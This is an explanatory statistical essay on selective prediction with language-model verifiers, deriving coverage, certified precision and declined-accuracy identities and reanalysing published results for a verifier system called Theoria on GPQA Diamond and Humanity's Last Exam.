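# Selective prediction with a verifier: measuring certified precision, coverage and the difference between certified and declined answers

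## What is counted when a system may decline to answer

Selective prediction is the branch of machine learning that studies systems allowed to leave some questions unanswered. For example, a program that reads handwritten digits can return "don't know" for a smudged one and pass it to a clerk. The aim is a lower error rate among the answers that people receive. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, give medical diagnosis and bioinformatics as typical fields of use. In such fields, users may tolerate a partial service, or they may need a lower error rate than any system that answers every question can achieve.

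Recent work on large language models often uses two components, a solver and a verifier. The solver proposes an answer, usually with its reasoning. The verifier examines the proposal without access to the answer key and either certifies it, so that the system returns the answer, or declines it. When researchers test such a system on a benchmark, a grader with the answer key then marks every proposed answer, including those the verifier declined. Outside the benchmark there is no answer key, so users have only the verifier's decision to rely on.

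### The two-by-two table

Each graded question has an answer that is either certified or declined and either correct or wrong, which gives four cells. The counts below are invented for a test of 200 questions.

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 108 | 12 | 120 |
| Declined | 32 | 48 | 80 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

Four proportions describe the table.

- Coverage, c, is the share of all questions on which the system gives out an answer: 120/200, or 60%.
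- Certified precision, P, is the share of certified answers that are correct: 108/120, or 90%. Its complement, 1 − P, is the selective risk, here 10%.
- Declined accuracy, D, is the share of declined questions on which the withheld answer was correct: 32/80, or 40%.
- Overall accuracy, A, is the solver's score when nothing holds its answers back: 140/200, or 70%.

El-Yaniv and Wiener define coverage and risk for a whole population of possible questions. In their notation, f is the solver and g is the selection function, which in the simplest case equals 1 when the system answers and 0 when it abstains. Coverage is the average value of g, E[g(X)], and risk is E[ℓ(f(X), Y) · g(X)] / E[g(X)], where the loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. They point out that nobody knows these quantities exactly, because nobody knows the population. Benchmark counts only estimate them. With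 120 certified answers, a precision of 90% has a 95% interval of about 83% to 94% by Wilson's method. For accuracy on the 80 declined answers, the interval is 30% to 51%.

### Two identities

The correct answers in the table are the correct certified ones plus the correct declined ones. Dividing by the number of questions gives

A = cP + (1 − c)D.

Subtracting both sides from P and collecting terms gives

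P − A = (1 − c)(P − D).

The left side is the system's gain in accuracy over answering every question. The right side is the share of questions declined multiplied by the difference in accuracy between the two groups. In the example, the gain is 20 points, which is 0.40 times a difference of 50 points.

The gain therefore depends on both the share of questions declined and the difference between P and D. A verifier that declines 5% of the questions can add at most five percentage points to the accuracy, however well it selects them. One that declines half of them at random adds nothing, since P and D are then equal on average. High certified precision is not evidence of a good verifier unless A is also known. If the solver is right on 90% of all questions, a certified precision of 90% is no improvement.

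The first identity can also recover a number that a publication leaves out. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) tested an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures in ten classes. Without abstention, its validation accuracy was 93.54%. At one setting with abstention, it answered 78.56% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. Solving for D gives (0.9354 − 0.7856 × 0.9908) / 0.2144, so the classifier would have correctly labelled about 73% of the images it declined. This figure is approximate because the overall accuracy comes from the full validation set and the other two numbers from a random half of it. The method did what it was meant to do, but a reader could not calculate this figure from risk and coverage alone.

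### The same answers on both sides

The identities are simple arithmetic, and they hold only if all their terms are computed over the same set of answers. The declined row has to contain the answers the system would have given had it not withheld them, and A has to count those answers together with the certified ones.

Experiments with language models can easily break this condition. These models usually sample their answers at random, so an overall accuracy measured in a separate run describes a different set of answers. The verification procedure may also change the answer. In *Theoria*, the system of Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), a failed audit can trigger a limited number of repairs before the system declines, so the certified answer may differ from the solver's first one. *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) describes a protocol in which one model, the prover, may revise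 its answer while another questions it. The high-confidence group contains only the questions on which the verifier accepted an answer that the prover never revised. An answer accepted after a revision counts towards the other group. If no attempt ends in acceptance without revision, a majority vote over the attempts decides the final answer.

In a protocol like that, cP + (1 − c)D is the accuracy of the whole procedure, including votes and revisions. It can differ from the solver's single-call accuracy. Subtracting the single-call accuracy from P mixes the effects of better selection and better answers, and the second identity does not apply to the difference.

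Blank answers also need a rule. If the solver produced nothing on some declined questions, counting those blanks as wrong gives a lower D than leaving them out. Either choice is defensible, as long as the same rule is used for A.

### Asymmetry as a gap and as a ratio

With a useful verifier, declined answers are wrong more often than certified ones. Two natural measures of this asymmetry are the gap P − D, in percentage points, and the ratio of wrong rates, (1 − D)/(1 − P). In the invented table, 60% of the declined answers are wrong against 10% of the certified ones, so the gap is 50 points and the ratio is 6. The CIFAR-10 classifier has a smaller gap, about 26 points, but a larger ratio, about 29.

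The disagreement arises because the solvers differ in accuracy. When a solver makes few mistakes, few can end up among the declined answers. If coverage c is no greater than accuracy A, the best possible verifier certifies only correct answers, and its gap is (1 − A)/(1 − c). This maximum is about 30 points for the image classifier, whose gap reached most of it. For the invented system the maximum is 75 points, and the gap was 50. The difference in raw gaps between a strong solver and a weak one therefore partly reflects the solvers' accuracy.

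The ratio has a different weakness because it divides by the certified error rate, which is often estimated from a handful of mistakes. If the grader finds that six of the twelve certified answers marked wrong in the table were correct, the gap rises from 50 to 55 points, while the ratio doubles from 6 to 12. If there are no certified mistakes, the ratio has no finite value.

The two measures also answer different practical questions. Multiplied by the share declined, the gap gives the gain in accuracy. The ratio, call it ρ, gives the factor by which the error rate falls:

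(1 − A)/(1 − P) = c + (1 − c)ρ.

In the example this is 0.6 + 0.4 × 6 = 3, and the error rate falls to a third, from 30% to 10%. Someone who handles the declined questions will care more about D itself than about either summary. If D is 73%, most of the answers sent for review were correct, and the reviewer will spend most of their time confirming them.

### Precision and recall

Recall is the share of correct answers that the verifier certifies. It equals cP/A, which is 108/140, or 77%, in the example. Precision has the same numerator, but its denominator is the number of certified answers.

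A verifier can have perfect precision and still reject many of the solver's correct answers. *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* (2015) describes two imaginary rejectors that both reject every misclassified item, but one also rejects some correct ones. Both have an accuracy of 1 on the items they accept. For a related reason, *Robust hyperspectral image classification with rejection fields* (2015), on labelling images recorded in many wavelengths, warns against using accuracy on accepted items to directly compare systems that reject different fractions. It uses a measure called classification quality, the share of all items that the system either labels correctly and accepts or labels incorrectly and rejects. For the invented table, that is (108 + 48)/200, or 78%. This gives a single number that works across different coverages, but it treats withholding a correct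 answer and releasing a wrong one as equally bad, which few people would accept in medicine, for example.

Sedoc and colleagues chose to report coverage instead of recall because they intend the declined questions for a stronger model, more computation or a human reviewer, and do not regard them as missed predictions. This is reasonable where such a second stage exists, because a correct answer that was declined then needs a second look but is not lost. If declined questions go unanswered, the correct answers among them are lost, and recall should be reported to measure that loss.

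Recall is also one half of a description of the verifier on its own. The other half is the share of *wrong* answers that it certifies, 12/60 or 20% in the example. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, writes β for the share of correct answers accepted and α for the share of wrong ones, and derives from Bayes' rule that

P/(1 − P) = A/(1 − A) × β/α.

Verification multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by β/α. In the example, the solver's odds are 140 to 60, or 2.33, and the factor is 0.771/0.20, or 3.86. Their product is 9, which corresponds to 90% precision. Coverage is c = Aβ + (1 − A)α. If β equals α, certification gives no information about correctness, and P, D and A are equal.

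The odds form shows how much the certified precision depends on the solver. If the verifier's β and α stay the same but the solver is right on only 20% of the questions, the solver's odds fall to 1 to 4 and the certified precision drops from 90% to about 49%. A precision measured with one solver or benchmark therefore does not transfer to another.

Using β and α from one table in another assumes that they stay the same. Aksu's derivation assumes that the verifier's errors are independent of the solver's, given whether the answer is correct. The formula holds within one table even without that assumption, because it is arithmetic. It may fail between tables because harder questions can produce more plausible mistakes, which a verifier may accept more often.

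### From Chow's reject option to neural networks

The subject began with machines that read printed characters. Chow's *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (1957) treated recognising degraded print as a problem in statistical decision theory. Chow assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions, and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss. He also considered minimising the error rate for a given rejection rate, which requires no weights. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) gave an optimum rejection rule and a general relation between the probabilities of error and rejection. The rule accepts a pattern if the probability of its most likely class is high enough, and rejects it otherwise. Applying it requires the class probabilities, which are seldom known in practice.

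El-Yaniv and Wiener gave the field the pair of measures in use today, and asked what can be guaranteed for a learner that has only a sample of labelled examples. They looked closely at the extreme requirement that the system never err on anything it answers, which declining everything meets trivially. Their setting is free of noise, meaning that some candidate rule labels every case correctly. With a finite set of candidate rules, the learner can keep all those that fit the training examples and answer only where they all agree. The correct rule is among them, so these answers are always right, and the guaranteed limit on the share of cases declined shrinks in proportion to one over the number of examples. With an infinite set, this limit can fail completely. For linear classifiers, there are distributions on which any zero-risk learner must decline everything. El-Yaniv and Wiener also remark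 that the best selection rule in their setting is not a threshold on the classifier's confidence, although most people used such thresholds.

Selective prediction nevertheless entered deep learning through thresholds. Geifman and El-Yaniv accepted a trained network's prediction whenever a confidence score reached a chosen level. They compared softmax response with Monte Carlo dropout. Softmax response is the largest of the network's outputs over the possible classes. Monte Carlo dropout runs the network several times with parts of it randomly switched off, and treats variation in the output as doubt. Neither score has to be a true probability, because a threshold works as long as likelier mistakes get lower scores. The two scores performed almost identically on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but on ImageNet, a much larger image benchmark, the error at 60% coverage was 10% with softmax response and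 above 20% with dropout. Both results used the same network and answered the same share of images, so the whole difference came from which images each score selected. Geifman and El-Yaniv plotted such comparisons as curves of risk against coverage, and added a procedure for choosing the threshold so that the error stays below a set limit with high probability.

### What a verifier adds to a confidence score

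Mathematically, a verifier is another selection function, so the same two-by-two table applies. It differs from softmax response and self-consistency in the information it uses, since both of those rely on the model that produced the answer. Self-consistency samples a language model several times and accepts an answer when enough samples agree, so it will accept a mistake that the solver makes every time. A verifier examines the argument separately and can in principle catch such a mistake.

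In Theoria, for example, a component called the formalizer rewrites the solution as a series of states, each listing what has been established and what remains to be found. Each step between states has a single justification: a citation, a computation or a fact given in the problem. Language models acting as judges then check whether that justification accounts for the *entire* change between the two states. For instance, a solution that divides by a quantity must first establish that the quantity is not zero. A reader can miss such an assumption in ordinary prose, but in the rewritten version it should appear as an unjustified change or a missing premise. Saldivar and Slivinski argue that a score alone doesn't show which premise the solver used or where an extra one was introduced.

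Sedoc and colleagues instead have the verifier question the prover. The prover breaks its case into three to five claims that can be checked separately. The verifier asks about the least justified claim, and the exchange continues until the verifier accepts, rejects or reaches the round limit.

The distinction between verifier and score is not sharp, however. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) split a scientific claim into conditions and have a separate model judge whether sentences of evidence support or contradict each one. They then reduce these judgements to a confidence score and apply a threshold, much as Geifman and El-Yaniv did. The score is the largest margin between support and contradiction for any critical condition, so one well-documented condition can produce high confidence while evidence on another is missing.

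A separate check also depends on the checker's ability. Sedoc and colleagues note that a model working near the limit of its own knowledge may reject sound arguments or miss flaws in bad ones. In Aksu's terms, either error pushes β/α towards 1. Some errors can't be detected from the argument itself. If the rewritten problem has "at least" where the original had "at most", every later step can be properly justified and the answer still wrong. To catch such errors, Theoria has a judge that compares the initial state with the problem text, but Saldivar and Slivinski accept that subtle misreadings can get through.

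"Certified" here means only that a verifier accepted the answer. It does not mean formally proved, as in proof assistants such as Lean, where a small trusted program checks every inference against a formal statement. It is also unrelated to certified robustness, a guarantee that small changes to an input, such as a few altered pixels, will not change a classifier's output. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) use the word differently, calling a group of questions certified when calibration data support a threshold that keeps the error rate under a chosen limit.

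## Sixty-five science questions: what happens at the extremes

Saldivar and Slivinski ran Theoria on 65 multiple-choice science questions, and the solver got six wrong. These counts are small enough that a reader can recalculate every measure by hand and see what each would be if the verifier certified everything, nothing or a single question. They are also too small to support some of the conclusions a reader might draw from the percentages.

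### How Theoria reaches a verdict

After the formalizer rewrites the solver's answer as a series of states, each change between states goes to a judge chosen by the type of justification given for it. One judge examines citations, another computations, and a third facts given in the problem.

Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, tested the same system on open-weight models. They also print a complete Theoria record of Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. It takes 16 steps, including a separate one for the fact that no prime divides 1. Thirteen steps are justified by citation and three by computation. The initial state contains only the goal. Step 1 assumes that there are finitely many primes, step 3 lists them as p₁ to pₙ, and step 5 introduces the number N = p₁ ⋯ pₙ + 1. Later steps establish that some prime q divides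 N but that none of the listed primes does, so the supposedly complete list is missing q. Step 16 drops the assumption and leaves only the conclusion.

Judges that inspect an argument this closely sometimes reject steps for trivial reasons. In step 2, the formalizer added that 2 is prime and shortened a label from "Assumption H (for contradiction)" to "Assumption H". The citation judge rejected the step because of the label. The pedantry filter, another model that reviews rejections, overruled this one because the label change was only a change of notation. The record counts as unconditionally certified, so certification does not mean that every judge accepted every step.

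If a rejection survives the filter, Theoria can still resolve it with a "convention lift", which adds an unstated convention to the argument as an explicit premise. Saldivar and Slivinski allow this only if practitioners assume the convention by default, it has a published source, and adding it fully answers the objection. In the open-weight runs, one lift set the speed of light to 1 in a relativistic calculation, which is common practice in physics. Another restricted a question about high-energy regularization to quantum field theories, so the certified answer is to a narrower question than the original. The model that proposes a convention also names its source, and Gupta and colleagues did not check those sources independently.

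The remaining rejections go back to the formalizer, which can correct the proof or request a new answer from the solver. Both kinds of retry have a limit. In the open-weight runs, the solver could produce up to three answers, and most configurations allowed six verification attempts. If the attempts run out, Theoria declines the question. It never releases an answer marked as low-confidence.

The filter and the convention lift apply only to rejections, so they can turn a rejection into an acceptance but not the reverse. Repairs also give an argument more chances to pass. These stages raise β, the share of correct answers accepted, and may also raise α, the share of wrong answers accepted. Saldivar and Slivinski's list of ways Theoria can fail includes a filter that overrides a substantive objection and a lift that treats an ambiguous assumption as standard.

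### The GPQA Diamond table

The 65 questions come from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 questions in biology, physics and chemistry with four options each, so guessing gets 25% of them right on average. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), a question qualified for the set only if two independent experts answered it correctly and most of the skilled non-experts who tried it did not. Saldivar and Slivinski published these counts:

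| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 33 | 1 | 34 |
| Declined | 26 | 5 | 31 |
| Total | 59 | 6 | 65 |

Coverage c is 34/65, or 52.3%. Certified precision P is 33/34, or 97.1%, and declined accuracy D is 26/31, or 83.9%. Overall accuracy A is 59/65, or 90.8%.

Both identities hold. The first gives 0.523 × 0.971 + 0.477 × 0.839 = 0.908, which is A. In the second, the gain P − A is 6.3 percentage points, and (1 − c)(P − D) is 0.477 times 13.2 points, which is also 6.3.

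Declined answers were wrong 16.1% of the time and certified answers 2.9%, a gap of 13.2 points and a ratio of 5.5. The gap makes the asymmetry look smaller than the ratio does, but with only six wrong answers to decline, it could not have exceeded 6/31, or 19.4 points, at this coverage. Withholding 31 answers cut the error rate among the answers returned from 9.2% to 2.9%, a factor of 3.1.

### All, none, random and one

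The table below compares Theoria with four simple rules on the same 65 answers. None of the rules requires examining the reasoning, though the last requires one question that the solver is sure to have answered correctly.

| Rule | Certified answers correct | Coverage | Certified precision | Declined accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certify all | 59 of 65 | 100% | 90.8% | undefined |
| Theoria | 33 of 34 | 52.3% | 97.1% | 83.9% |
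| Certify 34 at random | 30.9 of 34 on average | 52.3% | 90.8% on average | 90.8% on average |
| Certify none | 0 of 0 | 0% | undefined | 90.8% |
| Certify one easy question | 1 of 1 | 1.5% | 100% | 90.6% |

If a system certifies every answer, its certified precision equals its ordinary benchmark accuracy. A system without a verifier can therefore report a certified precision of 90.8% on these questions.

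If a system certifies nothing, its precision is 0/0, which is undefined, but software usually has to return a value. According to scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.precision score*, the precision function in this widely used Python library returns 0 with a warning if the classifier labels nothing as positive. For precision-recall curves, according to scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.precision recall curve*, the library instead sets the last point to a precision of 1 at a recall of 0 so that the graph starts on the vertical axis, although no threshold corresponds to that point. Jhawar, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, a method for judging from video whether two vesicles are still connected, define the selective risk as 0 when the system accepts nothing, which amounts to a precision of 1. This probably made little difference to their results, because they chose thresholds to answer 80%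 or 90% of the cases.

When a verifier certifies nothing, counting its precision as either 0 or 1 can make an average misleading. Suppose that a verifier has a precision of 90% in physics and certifies nothing in chemistry. Its average over the two fields is 45% if chemistry counts as 0, and 95% if it counts as 1. Chemistry gets the same score as if every certified answer were wrong in the first case, and a perfect score without any certified answers in the second. Leaving the precision blank and printing the counts avoids both problems.

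Random selection makes P, D and A equal only on average, so a single random selection can still have high precision by luck. If someone picks 34 of the 65 answers at random, the selection contains no wrong answers 0.9% of the time and exactly one 7.0% of the time. At low coverage, a random selection is often entirely correct because the solver is so accurate. Ten answers picked at random are all correct 35% of the time, and five are all correct 61% of the time.

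Certifying only one easy question makes this certain. Such a system also beats Theoria on several measures, with 100% precision, a gain over A of 9.2 points instead of 6.3, and an infinite ratio of wrong rates. Only the coverage and the number of certified answers show how little the system does.

### How much 34 answers can show

A confidence interval takes the number of certified answers into account. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. For a proportion p̂ observed in n cases, the textbook version, the Wald interval, is

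p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), with z = 1.96.

This formula fails when p̂ is close to 1. For one correct answer out of one, the square root is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%, even though a single answer leaves a lot of uncertainty. For 33 out of 34, it runs from 91.4% to 102.7%.

Wilson proposed a better interval in 1927. The Wald formula estimates the sampling error from the observed proportion p̂. Wilson instead considered each possible true value p, and calculated the error that would arise if that value were correct. The interval contains every p that satisfies

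|p̂ − p| ≤ z√(p(1 − p)/n).

Squaring both sides and solving for p gives the two limits:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

For Theoria, p̂ is 0.9706 and z²/n is 0.1130. The numerator is 1.0271 ± 0.0801, and dividing it by 1.1130 gives limits of 85.1% and 99.5%, the same as Saldivar and Slivinski report. As a check on the lower limit, if the true precision were 85.1%, the standard error for 34 answers would be 6.1 points, and the observed 97.1% would be 1.96 standard errors above the true precision.

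If all n certified answers are correct, the lower limit is n/(n + z²). For the single easy question this is 1/4.84, or about 21%, so a precision of "100%" is compatible with a verifier that is usually wrong. A verifier that makes no mistakes needs 35 certified answers to bring the lower limit above 90%, and 73 for 95%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on simulated evaluations with known true accuracies, generating 20,000 at each of four sizes from three questions to 100. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the Wald formula for large samples. Even with 100 questions, the 95% Wald intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, while Wilson's came close to 95% at every size. The two methods agree better as samples grow, but at Theoria's scale the choice matters. In an example from *Estimating Uncertainty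 in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), with 30 observations and a proportion of 88%, the Wald interval is 76.3% to 99.6% and Wilson's is 71.9% to 95.5%.

Theoria's interval of 85.1% to 99.5% includes 90.8%, the solver's accuracy without verification. This alone does not settle whether the verifier helped, because the 34 certified answers are among the 65 used to calculate the 90.8%. A proper test must compare the certified answers with the declined ones.

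### Testing the asymmetry

Saldivar and Slivinski describe the difference between wrong rates of 16.1% and 2.9% as "a strong asymmetry". Fisher's exact test gives the probability that a random verifier would do at least as well. With the totals fixed at 34 certified answers and six wrong ones, there are 82,598,880 ways to distribute the wrong answers over the 65 questions. None of the certified answers is wrong in 736,281 of these, and exactly one is wrong in 5,776,974. Together these make up 7.9% of the total, so the one-sided p-value is about 0.08.

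The two-sided version also counts results in the opposite direction that are no more likely than the observed one. The only such result is that all six wrong answers are certified. Its probability is 1.6%, which brings the p-value to 0.095. Both versions give p-values above the customary threshold of 0.05.

These p-values do not show that the verifier chose at random. Bowyer and colleagues note that Fisher's test is too conservative in small samples and recommend a Bayesian comparison instead. If all values of the two accuracies are equally plausible beforehand, the probability that certified answers really are more accurate than declined ones is about 96%. They also mention Newcombe's method, which combines two Wilson intervals into one for the difference and, for this table, gives a gap between −2 and +30 points. The evidence therefore favours a real difference but leaves its size uncertain.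 The ratio of 5.5 is best read as a description of these 65 answers.

The result also depends heavily on the grading of individual questions. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of correct and deliberately flawed solutions, lists seven of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions as unreliable because its experts disagreed with the question writers. At that rate, a sample of 65 would contain about two such questions. The one-sided p-value would fall to 0.02 if the one certified answer marked wrong was actually right, and would rise to 0.15 if one of the five declined answers marked wrong was actually right.

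More questions would help, since the same proportions on 130 questions would give a one-sided p-value of about 0.01. A harder benchmark would also help, because it would leave more mistakes to detect. Epoch AI's *rip classic benchmarks* uses GPQA as its main example of an outdated test and describes it as clearly saturated, meaning that strong models already answer most of it correctly.

### The correct answers that Theoria declined

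Theoria declined 26 of the solver's 59 correct answers, so its recall was 56%. A perfect verifier would have certified all 59 and reached 100% precision at 90.8% coverage.

Saldivar and Slivinski attribute the 26 losses to reasoning that the system could not turn into steps a judge can check. Gupta and colleagues explain that Theoria can record a decline after failing to construct an acceptable proof, before any judge has seen it, so a decline of this kind does not mean the answer is wrong. Theoria could have declined the five wrong answers for the same reason. The table shows that it withheld them, but not whether a judge found the mistakes.

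The share of questions certified also varied widely between fields. Theoria certified all seven questions in general physics and five of the seven in high-energy particle physics, but only seven of the 22 in organic chemistry. Saldivar and Slivinski suggest that chemical syntheses with many stages are hard to formalize. Organic chemistry accounts for about a third of the questions and almost half of the declines. Coverage on the other questions was 27/43, or 63%, so the overall figure of 52.3% partly reflects how many organic chemistry questions were in the sample.

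This pattern offers another possible explanation for the asymmetry. If the solver makes more mistakes in organic chemistry than in physics, a rule that declines most chemistry answers based on subject alone could produce a similar gap, even if it cannot tell a good chemical argument from a bad one. The published table does not break down the six wrong answers by field, so readers cannot use it to distinguish this effect from the detection of individual errors. Comparing certified and declined answers within each field would help distinguish them, but six mistakes across 11 fields would leave very little to compare.

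Saldivar and Slivinski conclude from these results, and from their main run on the harder benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, that precision is "an intrinsic property of the verification format", while coverage varies by domain. The odds formula from the previous section gives reason to doubt the claim about precision. On GPQA Diamond, the solver got 59 answers right and 6 wrong, so its odds of being right were already 9.8 to 1 before verification. Theoria accepted 56% of the correct answers and one of the six wrong ones, which multiplied those odds by 3.4, to 33 to 1. With the same acceptance rates, a solver that is right only half the time would have a certified precision of 77%.

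Even that projection is very uncertain, because the acceptance rate for wrong answers comes from six cases. Its Wilson interval runs from 3% to 56%, and at the upper end Theoria would accept wrong answers as often as correct ones. For a solver that is right half the time, the projected precision could be anywhere from about 50% to 95%.

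## Theoria on Humanity's Last Exam: one run, several asymmetries

Saldivar and Slivinski's main test of Theoria used almost three times as many questions as the GPQA Diamond test, and the solver made 30 mistakes instead of six. With that many mistakes, chance no longer plausibly explains the difference between certified and declined answers. The size of the difference is harder to state because the published results include three ratios for this run, each calculated from a different set of answers.

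The questions come from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark of 2,500 difficult questions in mathematics, the sciences, engineering and the humanities. Its answer key contains many mistakes. For example, one question is about speculative decoding, in which a draft model proposes text and a target model accepts or rejects it. It asks what share the target should accept if both models are the same. The original key gave "less than 1" because different hardware routines produce slightly different numbers, but in theory the share is exactly 1.

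In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the whole benchmark. They accepted 668 questions unchanged as the Gold subset, corrected another 1,143, and could not determine whether the remaining 689 were valid. For each question, outside experts reviewed the problem and the answer, several language models attempted it up to eight times, and the team compared the models' answers with the answer key. Internal experts then decided whether the question was sound.

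Comparing the answer key with models' answers helps find wrong keys, but it may also have excluded some sound questions that models consistently get wrong. Accuracy on Gold is therefore not comparable with an ordinary HLE score. The best model Zhai and colleagues tested got 40% of the original text-only questions right, while Theoria's solver, which could also search the web, got 83.8% of its Gold sample right.

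### The fifteen questions that never ran

Saldivar and Slivinski drew 200 text-only Gold questions at random, excluding the first 100 in the set, which they had used to develop the system. Nine runs crashed when a login failed to renew, and content filters blocked six more. Of the remaining 185 questions, Theoria certified 105 and declined 80. Two language models with access to the answer key graded the answers and agreed on 184 of the 185. Both graded 96 certified answers as matching the key, for a certified precision of 91.4% (95% Wilson interval 84.5% to 95.4%). This is largely a result about mathematics, which accounts for 73 of the certified answers. Precision was 68/73 in mathematics and 28/32 in all other fields combined.

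Coverage is 105/185, or 56.8%, if the 15 missing questions are left out, and 105/200, or 52.5%, if they count. The lower figure is the share of answers someone would have received after submitting all 200 questions. There is also a case for leaving out only the login failures, which gives 105/191, or 55.0%. These failures have nothing to do with verification and a second run would probably avoid most of them, whereas a content filter is likely to block the same question again.

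Saldivar and Slivinski report the 56.8%, which excludes failed runs. In their follow-up, Gupta and colleagues keep failed runs in the denominator. The choice does not affect precision, but overall accuracy and declined accuracy can be computed only for the 185 questions with completed runs, because nobody knows whether the solver would have answered the other 15 correctly. The calculations below use those 185 questions.

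### Four ratios from the same run

The table lists the three published ratios of wrong rates and a fourth that follows from the published counts.

| Ratio | Declined answers wrong | Certified answers wrong | Answers graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 34/80 (42.5%) | 9/105 (8.6%) | Declined: unclear. Certified: Theoria's final answers |
| 3.2 | 22/80 (27.5%) | 9/105 (8.6%) | Declined: the solver's own answers. Certified: Theoria's final answers |
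| 3.1 | 21/79 (26.6%) | 9/106 (8.5%) | Probably the solver's own answers, with one question in the wrong group |
| 3.6 | 22/80 (27.5%) | 8/105 (7.6%) | The solver's own answers in both groups |

Saldivar and Slivinski use the ratio of 5.0 in their conclusion. It requires 34 wrong answers among the 80 declined questions (42.5%), but they report elsewhere that the solver got only 22 of these wrong. They do not explain the other 12. They may have graded the last answer produced during the repair attempts, which could have been worse than the solver's original, or they may have counted questions without a final answer as wrong. They call the 42.5% wrong rate "strict" in one place and "adjudicated" in another, so the labels do not show which explanation is right.

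The ratio of 3.2 is based on the solver's 22 mistakes in the declined group but Theoria's nine mistakes in the certified group. Theoria's final answers may include repairs, and the solver's own answers were wrong on eight of the 105 certified questions.

Saldivar and Slivinski report the two percentages behind the ratio of 3.1 without counts. Neither percentage is possible with groups of 80 and 105, but both fit groups of 79 and 106. Moving one wrong answer from the declined group to the certified group changes 22/80 and 8/105 to 21/79 and 9/106. Their results for combinations of Theoria with other judges, discussed below, also add up only if Theoria certified 106 answers, so one question was probably counted in the wrong group.

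Only the ratio of 3.6 is based on the same kind of answer on both sides, as the identities from the first section require. The corresponding gap is 19.9 percentage points. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value below 0.001, compared with about 0.08 on GPQA Diamond. The 95% intervals are still wide, at about 1.7 to 7.7 for the ratio and 9 to 31 points for the gap. All three published ratios lie within the ratio's interval, so this run cannot show whether declined answers are three or five times as likely to be wrong as certified ones.

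The solver answered 155 of the 185 questions correctly, or 83.8%, while 91.4% of Theoria's certified answers were correct, a gain of 7.6 points. Selection alone would have raised accuracy by 8.6 points, because the solver had answered 97 of the 105 certified questions correctly. Theoria's changes to those answers then lowered accuracy by about one point.

Two published lists suggest how this happened. One contains the nine certified answers that disagree with the key, and the other, used to compare Theoria with other methods, contains eight errors by Theoria. Only six questions appear on both. If the list of eight refers to the solver's own answers, which would fit the count, Theoria corrected two wrong answers and replaced three correct ones with wrong ones, turning 97 correct answers into 96. Saldivar and Slivinski do not discuss the discrepancy, which could also come from separate rounds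 of grading.

### Strict and favorable precision

The precision of 91.4% is "strict", which means any answer that differs from the key counts as wrong. Saldivar and Slivinski also report a "favorable" precision, which gives credit when graders find a defensible reason for the difference, such as another convention or reading of the question. By this standard, all nine disputed answers count as correct and the precision is 105/105.

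They also put the nine disputes to a panel of four language models, two GPT and two Claude. Each model could vote for Theoria's answer, the answer key's or neither. The panel voted once with the answers unlabeled and once with the labels visible, and a verdict required at least three votes. Theoria's answer won both rounds in two disputes, and the key's answer won both in one. Saldivar and Slivinski class the other six as ambiguous.

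These votes do not support a precision of 100%. The favorable count includes the dispute that Theoria lost as correct, although its answer received no votes in either round. Crediting Theoria with only its two clear wins gives 98/105, or 93.3%. Adding all six ambiguous cases gives 104/105, or 99.0%, but that is generous because in two of them no model ever voted for Theoria's answer. In another, three models preferred its answer when it was anonymous, but only one did once the labels were visible. The panel also consists entirely of language models, which may miss the same errors as Theoria's judges.

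Medical statisticians call a similar procedure discrepancy analysis or discrepant resolution. Researchers compare a new diagnostic test with an imperfect reference test and retest only the patients on whom the two disagree. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, reports that this is usually inadvisable because it biases the estimates. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* singles it out in a discussion of inappropriate practices.

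Reviewing only the disagreements biases the score upward, because the review can raise the score but never lower it. If Theoria certified a wrong answer that matches a mistake in the key, that answer is among the 96 matches, which the panel did not examine. A fair review would also include a random sample of those matches.

The declined answers need the same treatment. Saldivar and Slivinski report no panel for the 22 declined answers on which the solver disagreed with the key, and some of those may also be defensible. If reviewers credit two of the nine certified disputes and none of the declined ones, the ratio of wrong rates rises from 3.2 to 4.1. If they credit eight of the nine, it reaches 29, although the verifier's decisions are unchanged. Crediting the same proportion of disputes in both groups leaves the ratio at 3.2.

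Strict precision is also biased, because it counts correct answers as errors when the key is wrong. But it applies the same rule to every answer, and other researchers can reproduce it from the key. Alternatively, experts could regrade all 185 answers without knowing which ones Theoria had certified.

### Asking one model to read the whole solution

Theoria makes many model calls for each question, so its results should be compared with those of a simpler method. Saldivar and Slivinski used two holistic judges, Claude Opus and Codex (running on GPT-5.5). Each judge reads a complete solution and returns a single confidence score between 0 and 1, without rewriting the solution or examining its steps separately.

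To compare the methods at matched coverage, Saldivar and Slivinski ranked the answers by each judge's score and accepted the top 105, the number that Theoria had certified. Of these, 97 were correct for Opus (92.4%) and 98 for Codex (93.3%), compared with 96 for Theoria (91.4%). Theoria therefore had no advantage in precision over a single reading by a judge, and Saldivar and Slivinski acknowledge that precision alone does not justify using it.

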